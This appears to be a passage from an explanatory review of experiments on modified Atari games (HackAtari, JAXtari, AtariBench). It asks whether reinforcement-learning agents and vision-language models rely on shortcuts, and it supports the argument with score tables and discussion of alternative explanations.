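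The agents that receive coordinate lists never see a picture, which helps rule out unfamiliar images as the cause of lower scores. In Frostbite, the player crosses a river by hopping between moving ice floes. When the variation lined the floes up and stopped them, these agents' score fell from 2,821 to 60. They may have learned to time their jumps to the moving ice, although the floes' new positions were unfamiliar too.

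Timing is also the obvious explanation for the result with stopped cars in Freeway, but a second version of that test complicates it. The cars are stopped in both versions, but in the second they are apparently at the edge of the screen.

| Agent | Normal traffic | Cars stopped | Cars stopped at the edge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |
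| M-DQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 |
| PPO | 31 | 7.6 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |

M-DQN, C51 and PPO can evidently cross a road without moving traffic, so they don't depend on the rhythm of the traffic. The position of the parked cars stopped them. Perhaps they had learned to wait whenever a car was close, which works only if the car then drives on. Nearby cars are relevant to crossing, so this would be a habit that training never corrected rather than reliance on a spurious feature. This explanation doesn't account for IMPALA, which did worse with the cars at the edge.

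The effect of shifting the shields is harder to interpret. An agent that always fires from the same few places may now hit a shield, or the small visual change alone may disrupt its play. Recording where the shots land would help distinguish these explanations.

A game variation gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut when the cue stays visible but points to the wrong action, as in lazy-enemy Pong. Even then, the agent's movements are more informative than its score, but the 2025 study reports scores. The study gives strong evidence that an agent can do well in a game without the skill a person would use. Its broader claim, that agents consistently rely on shortcuts, fits some of these failures better than others.

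### Training on the altered game

A variation that is easy for people might still be hard for a network. Delfosse and colleagues checked this in 2024 by training some PPO agents on the variations for 10 million frames. The last two columns show how agents with each kind of training scored on the variation.

| Variation | Original game | Variation, trained on original | Variation, trained on variation |
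| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway, all cars the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In the first five rows, training on the variation removed all or most of the drop. So the varied games are not too hard for the network, and the agents trained on the original games had learned something that did not carry over.

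The last two rows differ because, without monkeys or barrels, an agent earns nothing until it has climbed a long way, so it never learns what to do. These versions are harder than the originals for a network that learns from reward, even though people find them easier. When the researchers also started the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey, agents learned to reach it.

Agents can also train on an easier version of a game before playing the normal one. C51 agents failed to learn Freeway in one setting where rewards were especially rare. They succeeded after training for 7 million steps with the cars stopped, then 3 million in normal traffic.

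None of these experiments trained one agent on a mixture of variations and then tested it on new ones. They show that an agent can learn a particular altered game, but not that varied training would protect it against changes it hasn't seen in training. The Sonic and CoinRun results suggest that varied training would help only if the variation disrupts the cue the agent would otherwise use.

### Rebuilding the games in editable code

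Other researchers have started to use these variations. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, describes tests on Pong and on all 25 combinations of paddle and brick colours in Breakout.

Editing a console's memory, however, mostly lets researchers freeze or remove things. It can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, because the game doesn't store their positions in memory. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) avoided this limit in *JAXtari* by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that anyone can change the rules in the code. The new versions are also fast enough for an agent that learns from pixels to complete 100 million steps in about half an hour on a single graphics processor.

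The researchers trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on modified versions without further training. Performance change, calculated with the formula above, was negative for most modifications. In several games, pixel-based agents failed when only the pictures of objects changed and the gameplay stayed the same. These agents had trained without randomly repeated actions, so some may have relied on memorized timing.

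The rebuilt games differ slightly from the originals, and Delfosse and colleagues note that small differences in implementation prevent trained policies from transferring directly between two such simulators. This also complicates the argument from simplification, because a policy can fail on a near-copy of its own game even when nobody has deliberately removed a cue or changed the difficulty.

They also warn that not every modification is a meaningful test. Some leave the task intact, while others change its objective, difficulty or best strategy. For instance, their list includes versions that penalize shooting, and an agent that keeps shooting in those may have learned the original game perfectly well. They recommend separating changes to appearance, game behaviour and reward, and distinguishing simplifications from harder versions. Their summary figure combines many kinds of modification,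 and the study involved no human players. The study is good evidence that the agents are brittle, but it doesn't show how often they failed on easier versions.

More targeted tests are now simple to run. In Pong, for example, researchers can keep the score display at zero, which would help show whether an agent needs the digits. They can also make the opponent move at random, which would help show whether the agent uses the opponent's paddle to find the ball.

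### Models that did not learn from a single game

All the agents in these tests learned one game from its rewards, so their failures are weak evidence about vision-language models, which learn from large collections of pictures and text. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 Atari games. The game paused while a model chose its next one to ten actions, and each run covered 30 seconds of play. For 16 of the games, the researchers could also test a PPO agent trained on that game alone, and it ranked first in 14 of them.

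The models often misjudged which way objects were moving, and some repeated old sequences of actions whatever the screen showed. Some decisions also followed outdated text in the prompt that conflicted with the current picture. Following this text resembles a shortcut, but the misleading cue was in the record of earlier play, and the models had not learned the habit from game rewards.

Fu and colleagues used only the ordinary versions of the games. No published study seems to have tested vision-language models on the HackAtari or JAXtari variations, so it is unknown whether they would cross Freeway with the cars stopped. They may have learned from their training data that a stopped car is harmless. But a model that misjudges motion could do badly in both versions, in which case a low score would not show whether it relied on shortcuts.
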